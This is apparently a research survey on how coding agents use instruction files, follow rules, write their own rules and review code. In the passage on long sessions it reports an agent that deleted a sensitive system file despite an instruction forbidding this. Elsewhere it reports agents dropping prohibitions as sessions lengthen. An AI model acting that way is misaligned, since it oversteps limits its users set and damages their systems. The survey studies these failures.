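Khatri compared ways of delivering the same kind of knowledge to an agent. The agent had either no file, the full AGENTS.md always in its context, or a set of notes in the project, organized by topic, with a short hint to consult them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, with each task attempted three times in each condition.

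| Condition | Claude Code passes | Codex passes |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 24 of 45 (53%) | 30 of 51 (59%) |
| File always loaded | 25 of 45 (56%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Notes read on demand | 25 of 45 (56%) | 27 of 51 (53%) |

The differences are small, but the trial was too small to detect even large effects reliably. In Khatri's own simulation, a true effect of 30 points reached significance only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating the same tasks more often would hardly help, because most pass every time or fail every time whatever the agent reads. The comparison between the two ways of delivering notes is also flawed, because for two of the three projects the notes were 10 and 18 times as long as the AGENTS.md. The agents therefore had different material as well as different access to it.

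Khatri examined attempts that failed only one to four tests, where a single missing fact might have caused the failure. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after the failure. In another, it knew the right rule from the code but wired up the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked implementation skill rather than knowledge of the project. This is plausible for general guides like these, but Khatri says it is still an open question whether a file written to supply a fact the agent can't infer would help.

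Khatri also suggests that the earlier trials disagree because each tested a different family of agents, and tasks hard enough to be informative for one agent are trivial or impossible for another. The point about tasks is sound, since six of the 15 shared tasks had mixed results for exactly one of the two agents. But it explains the disagreement poorly, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too, and the trial that found savings measured time and tokens, not success.

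Agents may also fail to open on-demand notes unless reminded, a weakness that Khatri's hint concealed. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of coding agents and their rule files, cites an earlier experiment in which agents without a reminder opened a policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

### Which instructions help or harm

An instruction file mixes several kinds of text, and a trial of whole files can't show which kind affects the agent's performance. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) separated five kinds: an overview of the project, descriptions of its functions, details of the implementation, guidance on testing, and steps for rebuilding the code. For each of five small Python libraries, they had models write a file for every one of the 31 possible combinations. An agent then had to rebuild the library from scratch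 using only the file.

About 13% of the libraries rebuilt with GPT-5.4 passed all the original tests, while none rebuilt with Gemma 4, an open-weight model, did. GPT-5.4's pass rate was highest, at 16%, when the file included rebuilding steps, and lowest, at 6%, when it included implementation details. The published percentages imply that five of the 80 libraries built with implementation details passed, against about 15 of the 75 built without them. Implementation details therefore appear to have lowered the pass rate, but each combination ran once per library, the models sometimes put material from one category into another, and every condition included a file. Polandra and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Rebuilding a library from a description is also a very different task from avoiding a known mistake in existing code.

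Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, collected 25,532 rules from 679 files on GitHub and made more than 5,000 test runs. Randomly chosen rules and expert-selected rules both improved success by 13.8 points. According to the abstract, every individual rule that helped was a prohibition, such as "do not refactor unrelated code", and every one that harmed was a positive directive, such as "follow code style".

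The gain came from a subset of benchmark tasks that discriminate well between conditions, so it would probably be smaller across ordinary work. For a team that writes corrections, the equal gain from random rules matters more. If unrelated rules help as much as relevant ones, the improvement doesn't come from the rules' content. Perhaps any list of rules makes an agent more cautious. A team that added a rule and saw better results could easily credit the rule's content wrongly.

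Following an outdated rule is harmful. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on projects where the instruction file no longer matched the code. The agents followed the file in about 90% of choices. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and that the project's tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. This is strong evidence that a single written sentence can improve or worsen an agent's choices.

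### How often models follow each rule

Adherence to rules has to be measured separately, because task success barely reflects it. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, July 2025) introduced IFScale, the best-known test of long lists of instructions. The model writes a business report that must contain up to 500 given words, and a program counts how many appear. When all 500 were required, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Some models were almost flawless up to a threshold and then declined quickly, while others declined steadily from the start. Most errors were omissions, and models tended to favour words early in the list.

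Those limits are out of date. In May 2026 Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, repeated the test. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that current models included all 500 words, so the company lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000 words, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% at that length, though its share dipped once, at 4,000.

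A rule to include a word is easy to follow, however, because the model never has to judge whether it applies and it rarely conflicts with the task. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested rules closer to those in real instruction files, such as running a check after each change, in *Harness-IF*. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with several turns and 25 to 35 rules. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, following 85.9% of the rules that applied. GPT-5.5, which could track thousands of words, followed 83.1%, and the lowest-scoring model followed 72.1%.

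Huang and colleagues also ran tasks without the rules to see what models do by default. They used these runs, and their own judgement where the runs were lacking, to identify rules that conflict with a model's default behaviour. Every model followed these rules less often, by 5.8 points on average. The score on these rules is the relevant one for corrections, because a team writes a correction when the model's default was wrong. The overall score includes rules that the model would have satisfied anyway.

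The exact percentages in Harness-IF are less certain than they look, because another model, GPT-5.2, took part in 87% of the verdicts. In an earlier check, the judging setup agreed with human reviewers 69% of the time, and replacing the judge with another model gave the same verdict in only 62% of a small sample. Model judges can also be far too lenient. *Instruction Capacity*, a survey of research by Kutomanov (2026), cites a 2025 test with ten instructions per answer in which a model judged 65.7% of answers to be fully compliant and a program only 21.3%. In the part of Harness-IF that code alone could score, the gap between all rules and those that oppose defaults grew to 13 points.

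Rearranging the configuration file is unlikely to improve adherence much. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied four features of file structure across 1,650 Claude Code sessions and found no detectable effect on adherence.

### The chance of following every rule

High adherence to each rule can still leave few answers that follow all of them. Suppose a model follows each of $n$ applicable rules with probability $p$, and breaking one rule makes it neither more nor less likely to break another. The chance that it follows every rule is then

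$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n$$

| Adherence to each rule | 10 rules | 18 rules | 30 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 83% | 74% | 45% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% | 21% | 2% |
| 86% | 22% | 7% | 1% | almost 0% |

Microsoft's file levelled off at 18 rules, about as many as applied in an average Harness-IF run. The best model followed 86% of the rules that applied. At that rate, about one run in 15 would have no violations, assuming that breaking one rule doesn't affect the chance of breaking another.

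This result depends heavily on the assumption that violations are independent. They probably cluster, because a confusing task or an overlong session makes several of them likely at once, and this leaves more runs clean than independence would. With 18 rules and 95% adherence to each, the true share of clean runs could be anywhere from 10%, if no two violations ever fell in the same run, to 95%, if they always fell together. The formula also holds $p$ fixed as the list grows, but adherence to each rule tends to drop, so the formula tends to overstate the share of clean runs for longer lists.

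Models still score low on tests of following many written rules. *AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions from real agent applications, with about 12 constraints each, and the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. If each constraint is followed or broken independently, that corresponds to about 90% adherence per constraint. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) raised the number of rules from 10 to 160. According to Kutomanov's summary, by 80 rules almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one, regardless of the rules' format or position in the prompt. Newer models will have raised that number, but the problem persists. *ComplexIF* (November 2026), a benchmark of conversations with many constraints, tested 14 models and remains far from solved, even though a strong model had solved each task while the researchers were building it.

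A few rules often account for most failures. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave an older model, GPT-4o, six code-style rules one at a time. The model followed three of them every time and a fourth 99.2% of the time, but it kept to the limit on line length in only 86.8% of cases and the limit on variable-name length in 79.4%. Multiplying the six rates gives a 68% chance of following all the rules. If a linter enforced both length limits, that chance would rise to 99%. Checks outside the model also seem to help on a larger scale. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that ContextCov, a system that turns rules from AGENTS.md into such checks, reached 88.3% compliance, against 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

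### Constraints lost in long sessions

Coding agents work for hours, and they may follow a rule less reliably as a session goes on. The SEQUOR benchmark measures how well models follow, over 50 turns, constraints taken from real conversations. According to Kutomanov's summary, adherence fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several at once. Replacing a constraint partway through restored adherence to its initial level, but adherence then declined faster.

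A rule can disappear from the context, for example when software summarises or cuts off old messages, or it can remain there without affecting what the model does. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found both failures in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a study of more than 3,100 agent runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. In one case, an agent read an instruction not to modify sensitive system files, and later wrote and ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. A lost rule needs to be reloaded, while one that the model disregards may need to be repeated close to when the model acts, or enforced by a check in code.

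Neither problem was the main reason agents failed on long tasks. Lost context, disregarded constraints and false assumptions together accounted for 27.5% of the failures that Wang and colleagues classified. Errors in planning and in carrying out the task made up most of the rest. These shares are rough because a model classified the failures, and the researchers checked its classifications against a human's on only 40 runs.

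Agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents in a long debugging session with three requirements and five prohibitions. As the session went on, the agents increasingly broke the prohibitions but still met the requirements. The difference was significant for three of the four models with detailed data and absent for Gemma 4. Compliance with one requirement, starting each reply with "STATUS:", stayed near 100% throughout. Perhaps each reply with the prefix serves as an example for the next, while obeying a prohibition leaves nothing in the conversation to copy. Checking only for the prefix would have missed the broken prohibitions.

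This seems to conflict with the finding that prohibitions were the only rules that helped individually. Both can be true if prohibitions work well in tasks of ordinary length and weaken in long sessions. In Harness-IF, where each task had a few turns, models broke prohibitions and upper limits slightly less often than rules that demanded an action (20.8% vs. 23.8%).

A model can restate a rule accurately and still break it. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) defines a "knows-but-violates" rate for cases in which a model breaks a constraint during a conversation but can still restate the constraints accurately at the end. Repeating the rules is more useful than asking the model to restate them. Kutomanov also reports that, in a 2024 test with conversations of up to 20 turns, copying all the requirements to the end of the input raised adherence by 22.3 points on average.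 Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system applies the same idea more selectively by inserting a rule when the relevant decision comes up.

### Recurrence of a team's own mistakes

None of these trials measured how often a team's past mistakes recurred with and without a rule written against each one. The trials of instruction files used general guides and measured success, time or cost. The adherence benchmarks used rules that researchers had selected, not corrections of the tested model's own errors. Zhou and colleagues' test with 19 tasks and the calligraphy business's replays come closer because they used real corrections, but neither followed a growing file through months of ordinary work. Microsoft followed one for four weeks, but without a comparison.

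Testing a single rule takes many tasks when the mistake is rare. If an agent made a particular mistake in 10% of relevant tasks and a rule cut that to 3%, a trial would need about 190 relevant tasks in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few teams meet the same situation that often. They could instead pool results for many mistakes, randomly withholding each rule from half of the sessions where it applies and recording every occasion when the agent could have made the mistake. That would estimate the average effect of the rules in the file, but not whether any one rule is worth keeping.

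## Experiments in which a system writes its own rules

The feedback loop at Microsoft relied on engineers to turn review comments into rules. Many research systems leave that step to a model. They follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The agent attempts a task with its current rules.
2. A model diagnoses the attempt, using whatever feedback is available.
3. A model proposes a change to the rules.
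4. The system tests the changed rules on other tasks.
5. It keeps the change if the results improve and otherwise restores the old text.

Ray and Goyal write the second and third steps as

$$g = D(\tau, R(\tau)), \qquad x' = U(x, g)$$

The diagnosis $D$ turns the agent's actions $\tau$ and their score $R(\tau)$ into written feedback $g$, and the update $U$ uses $g$ to turn the old rules $x$ into new rules $x'$. A language model performs both steps and can get either wrong, whereas training calculates how each weight should change.

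Two systems from 2023 established the approach. In Reflexion, an agent writes feedback on a failed attempt and reads it before trying the same task again. ExpeL extracts lessons from a set of training tasks and retrieves them for later tasks. This is harder because the lessons have to help with tasks the agent has not seen.

### Adding items instead of rewriting the playbook

A model that rewrites its whole playbook after each task can lose most of the text in one step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report this in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They ran an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated email, file storage and other apps. At step 60 the playbook had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the playbook to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with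 no playbook.

Their own system, ACE, later presented at ICLR 2026, only adds or adjusts single items. It divides the work among three roles. The generator attempts the task and marks which items in the playbook helped or misled it. The reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and the curator turns them into short new items. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole text. Each item has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or harmed.

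Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with GEPA, which searches over whole prompts. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts, runs one of them on a few tasks, has a model read the record and propose a revision, and tests the result. It keeps prompts that do best on particular development tasks (tasks set aside for comparing candidates), even if other prompts have better average scores. Later revisions can therefore build on a prompt that solves one unusual kind of case.

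In the main tests, DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open-weight model, played all three roles in ACE. It learned from training tasks and then attempted new ones. In FiNER, the model labels terms in financial reports, and in Formula it does financial calculations. The AppWorld figures are lower than those above because each is an average of four scores.

| Benchmark | No learned text | GEPA | ACE, shown correct answers | ACE, not shown them |
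|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 46.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 73.5 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 71.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |

Hiding the correct answers made little difference on AppWorld, where crashing code provides feedback. On FiNER, where a wrong label produces no error message, almost all of the gain disappeared without the answers. When ACE learned during the test, again without answers, its FiNER score fell to 67.3, below the score with no playbook. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading signals that pollute the playbook.

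ACE does not test a new item on other tasks before adopting it, so it needs fewer attempts to build its playbook. On AppWorld it needed 357, compared with 1,434 for GEPA. The separate reflector seems to matter less than the itemised playbook, since ACE still scored 55.1 on AppWorld without the reflector and without repeated passes over the training tasks. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later system that also revises the procedure for building the playbook. This system reached higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many attempts.

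### What a final failure leaves open

Suppose the shop's assistant looks up an order, opens a help page, counts the days and grants a refund that it should have refused. If the only feedback is that the outcome was wrong, the right lesson could be to ignore that help page, to count from the delivery date, or to check whether the item was on sale. Each rule would prevent some failures and cause others. An early mistake also affects the later steps, so the last step before the failure may have been reasonable given the earlier ones.

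Ray and Goyal break the problem into four questions, and a loop works only if the answer to all four is yes. The first is execution, or whether the agent can follow a good rule. The second is evidence, or whether the record shows which decision mattered. The third is update, or whether a model can turn that evidence into a rule with the right trigger, action, scope and exceptions. The fourth is selection, or whether testing can separate helpful rules from harmful ones.

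They tested two models with seven billion weights each, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight kinds of short text game, such as collecting coins, sorting objects and reading maps. To check execution, they wrote one rule for each kind of game. These rules raised the success rate from 15.63% to 20.63%, so the models could use good advice when people supplied it. The models' own rules did not produce a reliable gain:

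| Source of the rules | Change in success, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People | +5.00 | 1.88 to 9.38 |
| Step-by-step records of the games | −1.88 | −5.62 to 1.88 |
| Paired branches | −1.25 | −3.75 to 0.00 |
| GEPA | +1.25 | −3.13 to 5.63 |

More evidence helped somewhat. When the learning model received only the outcome and the last 12 actions, its rules lowered success from 16.88% to 11.25%. With step-by-step records, success was 15.00%, still no better than without learned rules. To create the paired branches, which were meant to isolate a single decision, the system returned to one point in a failed game, tried two different actions and compared the outcomes. It found 19 pairs with different outcomes, but the models produced only seven valid rules from them.

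The GEPA result is inconclusive. Its interval includes the full five-point gain from the human rules, while the intervals for the other two methods exclude it. GEPA also relied on the same small model to play the games and to reflect on them.

An audit of 32 rules from the experiment with game records suggests that the update step is a major weakness. Only seven were usable strategies. Nine were too vague to affect the next action, five relied on details of one particular game, nine were wrong about the goal or the cause, and two were malformed. One of Mistral's rules told the agent to take a coin whenever the south door was open, even if there was no coin in sight. Fuller records raised the number of usable rules only from three to four out of 16. The 80-word limit cannot explain the shortage of usable rules, because the human rules had only 15 to 38 words. The audit is only a rough guide,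 since one person classified the rules and knew where each came from.

Selection also failed in the experiment with paired branches. The system tested each rule on eight games before deciding whether to keep it, and it kept a rule for the coin game that then cut wins from five in 20 to one in 20. Eight games are too few to judge a rule. Suppose a rule has no effect and the agent wins a fifth of its games with or without it. If the games are independent, the agent will still win more often in eight games with the rule than in eight without it 37% of the time.

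### Verdicts and corrections

Tablan and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback. Their agent handled 97 customer requests at a simulated bank, four times each. It tried all 97 before repeating any, so a lesson from one attempt could help with the next attempt at the same request. GPT-5.2 played the customer, so the wording varied. An attempt succeeded if the bank's database ended in the correct state. Even without a memory, the agent could search the roughly 700 policy documents that governed the tasks.

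One kind of feedback showed only whether the agent had succeeded. It did not include the correct actions, so after a failure the agent's instructions required only a lesson about what to avoid. The other kind also gave the agent the correct sequence of actions after each failed attempt. Ordinary code compared this sequence with the agent's actions and rejected any rule that left out a critical detail, such as a product name or an amount.

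The agent labels a rule as verified if it comes from a success or a correction. Later lessons may not contradict or weaken a verified rule, except when two situations look alike but call for different actions. In that case, the agent merges the two rules into one with two branches. In the shop, such a rule might read: "WHEN a customer asks for a refund after 14 days: IF the product is defective THEN open a warranty claim; IF the customer has changed their mind THEN decline." The agent must copy each action word for word from its source, and each condition must be something the customer observably says or does. The merged rule also identifies the one it replaces. This resembles the way the Microsoft team narrowed Rule 1, except that the model has to detect the conflict itself. Tablan and colleagues did not test how much the merging contributes.

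| Model | Feedback | Successful attempts | Requests solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | Correction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correction | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 0.83 |

With corrections, Mistral went from solving 9 requests in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and Sonnet went from 26 to 48. Mistral's hold rate was 0.65 with corrections, but it was already 0.61 without a memory because Mistral tended to pass the same easy requests again. The difference is therefore little evidence that corrections made its successes last.

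The lessons seem to have helped only when the same request was repeated. In the first round, both models did about as well as they did without a memory, even though by the end of that round the memory held lessons from most of the other requests. Repeated requests are what matter for correcting a recurring mistake, but real customers seldom repeat a request this closely.

Mistral with corrections solved 22 of the 84 requests that it never solved without a memory. Some of these successes were luck, since the published results for each request show that it solved three of the 22 on the first attempt, before receiving any correction for them.

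Each model also did better than its own baseline when it read the memory the other had built. Mistral succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet's rules, compared with 23.7% in the fourth round of building its own. Its average across all rounds was 17.0%, but that includes the early rounds, when its memory was nearly empty, so comparing against it probably overstates any advantage of Sonnet's rules.

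These results come from the company that makes the memory system, and it ran each condition only once. The feedback was also always correct, whereas a shop would have to rely on employees' corrections, which can be late or wrong.

### Whether an edit fixes the failure that prompted it

A loop can improve an agent even if its diagnoses are useless, as long as the testing step keeps the changes that happen to work. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, He (2026) checked for this in the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which revises the program code around a coding model, while the other systems in this section revise written rules. It usually picks a random task that the agent failed and shows the failure to a model, which proposes an improvement. If the failure guides the change, the revised agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks its predecessor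 failed.

He found no sign of this in 145 revisions. The revised agents solved 8.3% of the failed tasks that prompted the revisions and 11.6% of the other failed tasks. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points, so any benefit was probably small. The best agent in the main run solved 50% of its programming tasks, compared with 20% for the original. When he simulated the same process with changes that neither helped nor harmed on average, the median best score was 51%. Selection alone could therefore have produced the improvement, although the simulation does not prove that it did. In a run that always continued from the latest working agent, whatever its score, the best result after 80 rounds was 23%.

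The proposing model had instructions to suggest general improvements, which makes a targeted fix less likely. Still, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found something similar for prompts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and in some runs gave it wrong answers to learn from. The prompts from those runs did not perform significantly worse. Melcer and colleagues think the learned text is mostly general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short enough to finish. This would also explain why randomly chosen rules helped coding agents as much as expert-selected ones. The finding is weaker for runs that tested each new prompt before adopting it, because there were only five such runs per condition.

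Feedback can guide a revision when the model sees the failed question along with its correct answer. In a controlled experiment, He had the small model Qwen3-4B revise its own three-line playbook this way. The revisions fixed 51.9% of the questions that prompted them and 27.4% of the other failures. But the overall score fell by 19 points. The net change from an edit is

$$\Delta = \frac{rF - b(N-F)}{N}$$

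where $N$ is the number of questions, $F$ the number the model previously got wrong, $r$ the share of those that the edit repairs, and $b$ the share of correct answers that it breaks. The model started with 37 failures among 180 questions. On average, a revision repaired 28% of the failures and broke 31% of the correct answers, which gives a loss of about 19 points. More than half of the broken answers failed because they ran too long or had the wrong format, and most of the loss came from revisions that rewrote the playbook's line on length and format.

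The more accurate an agent already is, the smaller the share of its correct answers an edit can break and still help. If the agent gets 90% of its tasks right, an edit that fixes half of the failures improves accuracy only if it breaks fewer than one in 18 of the correct answers.

He also planted wrong rules in the playbook, and this time the revisions raised the score by an average of 5.4 points. After failures caused by a rule to round results to the nearest ten, the model usually restricted the rule to questions that asked for rounding. But none of its 12 revisions fixed the problem caused by a rule to write numbers as words, which made the agent answer "five" where the test expected "5". In six of them, the model concluded that the agent had disobeyed the rule, although obeying it had caused the failure. Two revisions stated the rule more firmly.

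A second study protected the answer format from editing and measured success on new questions. With the rounding rule planted, eight rounds of revision raised accuracy by 13 to 15 points, and GEPA did equally well. With no planted rule, neither changed accuracy by even one point. Without any planted error, another agent that wrote code to query a shop database improved by 9.8 points. Many of its failures had the same few causes, such as comparing dollars with cents, but He's setup specified which part of the code or guide to edit. These experiments suggest that a loop helps when many failures share one repairable cause. He did not vary that factor on its own, so other differences between the agents may have contributed.

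### When recording a failure makes it likelier

When a tool call fails, most agent software leaves the call and its error message in the context so that the model can learn from them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this discourages six small models from making the same call again. If $a$ is the failed call, $o$ the error message and $C$ the context before the attempt, the benefit of the record is

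$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C, a, o)$$

A positive $G$ means that the record makes the failed call less likely, but $G$ was negative for all six models. Among four possible calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models wrote their single most likely output, they produced that exact call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

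The main cause was the text of the failed call. Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that 83% of the effect remained, so the models were mostly copying what was in their context. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls did not reduce the effect. Deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had led to the mistake. Of the changes to the context, replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong worked best, removing 76% of the effect.

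This is a reason for a team writing rules to describe a mistake without quoting it. But the largest of these models had only 1.7 billion weights, and the effect shrank with size within each family of models. Bigger models seem able to benefit from quoted mistakes. In Tablan and colleagues' experiment, the lessons drawn from uncorrected failures quoted the wrong action, and Mistral Large still improved. The list of banned expressions in Lita's prompt also came with examples, and those expressions almost disappeared from its messages.

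### Results with stronger models

Several of the discouraging experiments used small models as the learners, but frontier models write no better rules when they have no experience to draw on. In *SkillsBench* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues had three agents, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write skill files for themselves before attempting each of 87 tasks. Their pass rates fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points, whereas skill files that people had prepared raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Li and colleagues found that the agents sometimes did not open their own files, used up working time writing them, or followed errors stated confidently in them. On the financial tasks in *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), prepared skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528, while self-written ones left it at 0.371.

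Frontier models usually do better when given skills drawn from earlier attempts. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had five models write skills from records of agents' successes and failures, then tested each agent on new tasks with the skills written from its own records. The tests covered six agents and five fields, from spreadsheets to web search. Skills improved performance in 75% of the 150 combinations of writer, agent and field, and reduced it in most of the rest. As an agent, GPT-5.4 benefited in 24 of its 25 combinations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 15. Models that were good at a task did not necessarily write useful skills for it. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 had the highest score without skills, but the skills it wrote helped least, while those from the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite helped most.

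In three fields, Huang and colleagues varied the mix of successes and failures in the records, and in all three the skills that a model wrote from failures alone were the worst. A success shows at least one course of action that works, while a failure only rules out one of many. This is probably also why corrections helped Tablan and colleagues' agent more than verdicts did.

A system that repeatedly revises its skills can match human authors, at least on tasks it can practise. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a pass rate of 60.7% on SkillsBench with skills that its optimiser had refined over many rounds, compared with 56.4% with human-prepared skills and 45.5% with none. The refined skills are specific to each task, so the comparison shows little about how well they would work on other tasks.

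Where quality is a matter of judgement, feedback from another model can be enough for a system to improve. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro wrote short texts, which a model judge scored against criteria the writers could not see. All three saved notes on the judge's comments and improved within two rounds. In a longer run of 12 mixed tasks, Sonnet scored 0.78 with its notes and 0.52 without feedback. The benchmark is small, and the same judge gave the feedback and the scores, so the notes may partly reflect that judge's preferences.

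Informative feedback is the condition with the clearest support, because Zhang et al. and Tablan et al. each varied it while keeping the model and tasks the same. A shared cause or a recurring situation also seems to matter, though no experiment isolated it. The effect of model strength is harder to judge because the experiments with small models also differed from the successful ones in tasks and feedback. Even GPT-5.5 wrote harmful skills when it had no attempts to learn from.

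Each rule still needs testing even when the feedback is good, because bad rules can read well. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would work better. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, which is about chance. When the skills' actual performance differed by at least five points, it usually preferred the worse one, choosing correctly only 15.8% of the time. The better skills tended to describe a specific way of failing, give a concrete remedy and list risky actions to avoid. When GPT-5.4 judged by these three features, its accuracy rose to 73.8%, though that figure is probably too high because the researchers had derived the features from the same comparisons. Telling a model to write skills with these features improved results in all nine combinations they tried, by an average of 1.55 points.

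## Tests of reviewer agents

GPT-5.4 could not tell helpful skill files from harmful ones by reading them. A reviewer agent has the narrower job of deciding whether one piece of work is right for one task, but it also usually decides by reading.

The simplest way to arrange such a review is to ask the model that wrote a draft to check it in the same conversation. A team can also open a fresh session, with the same model or a different one, so that the reviewer reads the draft without the conversation that led to it. Products that review code often have several agents search for faults in parallel and another agent discard the mistaken findings. Software can also run the code and give the reviewer the results. In the shop, a program could calculate the last day for a refund and show it to the reviewer next to the draft.

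When they find a fault, some reviewers only return a verdict, some write comments for a person to read, and others rewrite the draft. Rewriting can do the most damage, because a reviewer that wrongly rejects correct work also replaces it.

### Checking one's own answer

In 2023 *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reported that a model asked to reconsider its answer without outside feedback may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, cites that paper and later work showing that self-correction can succeed when the feedback is reliable, for instance when it comes from running the code.

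More recent models still change some of their correct answers to wrong ones. Zhang (2026, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers to questions on reading, arithmetic and causal inference. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. As with He's playbook revisions, the net effect depends heavily on how many answers were right initially. Llama 3.1 8B, which initially got only 17.4% of the arithmetic problems right, corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong, for a gain of 25.5 points. A model that started at 90% with the same two rates would lose almost 14 points. A stronger model would presumably make fewer right answers wrong, but it would also have few errors to correct.

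The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to reconsider the same set of answers about short texts. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral instruction lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change made more answers wrong than they corrected.

The errors that a more accurate model still makes may also be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports that DeepSeek solved 94% of 500 arithmetic problems and corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 26.8%. But DeepSeek made only about 30 errors and corrected about five of them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

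For stronger commercial models, the results depend on which model wrote the draft. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft but could not run any code, and it had to return a complete program whether or not it changed the draft.

| Writer | Reviewer | Problems solved | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
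|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | | |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs considerably, so the warning from 2023 does not hold for every newer model. Some of its drafts may have had faults that were easy to fix. Opus spent 86 seconds on a first draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, and may already have done the checking that a review would add. Some repairs also had nothing to do with reasoning. In one published example, the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had kept the test software from reading the program.

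When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it broke 13 that had worked, in one case by replacing a sound method with one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer should first decide whether to intervene, a step their prompt did not ask for. No pairing beat Opus working alone, and using Opus alone cost about half as much as having Opus review GPT-5.5's drafts.

When asked a specific question, a model can find faults that it did not avoid while writing. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers returned 89 programs with mathematically proven security flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models flagged 70. This is encouraging for a team with a list of known mistakes, since its reviewer can check for each one. But every program was vulnerable, so the test did not measure how often the models would wrongly flag secure programs.

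### Errors that author and reviewer share

A reviewer agent that starts in a fresh session doesn't see whatever misled the author agent in the conversation, such as an outdated help page. But if it runs on the same weights, it still shares any errors the author agent learned in training.

Models may fail to correct some errors because they review their work in the same conversation that produced it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites work by Tsui, who found that models correct an error more readily when it comes from outside than when it is in their own output. Adding just the word "Wait" prompted more corrections. Tsui attributes the difference to training data with few examples of a model correcting itself. If the shared conversation were the main obstacle, moving the review to a fresh session should help a great deal.

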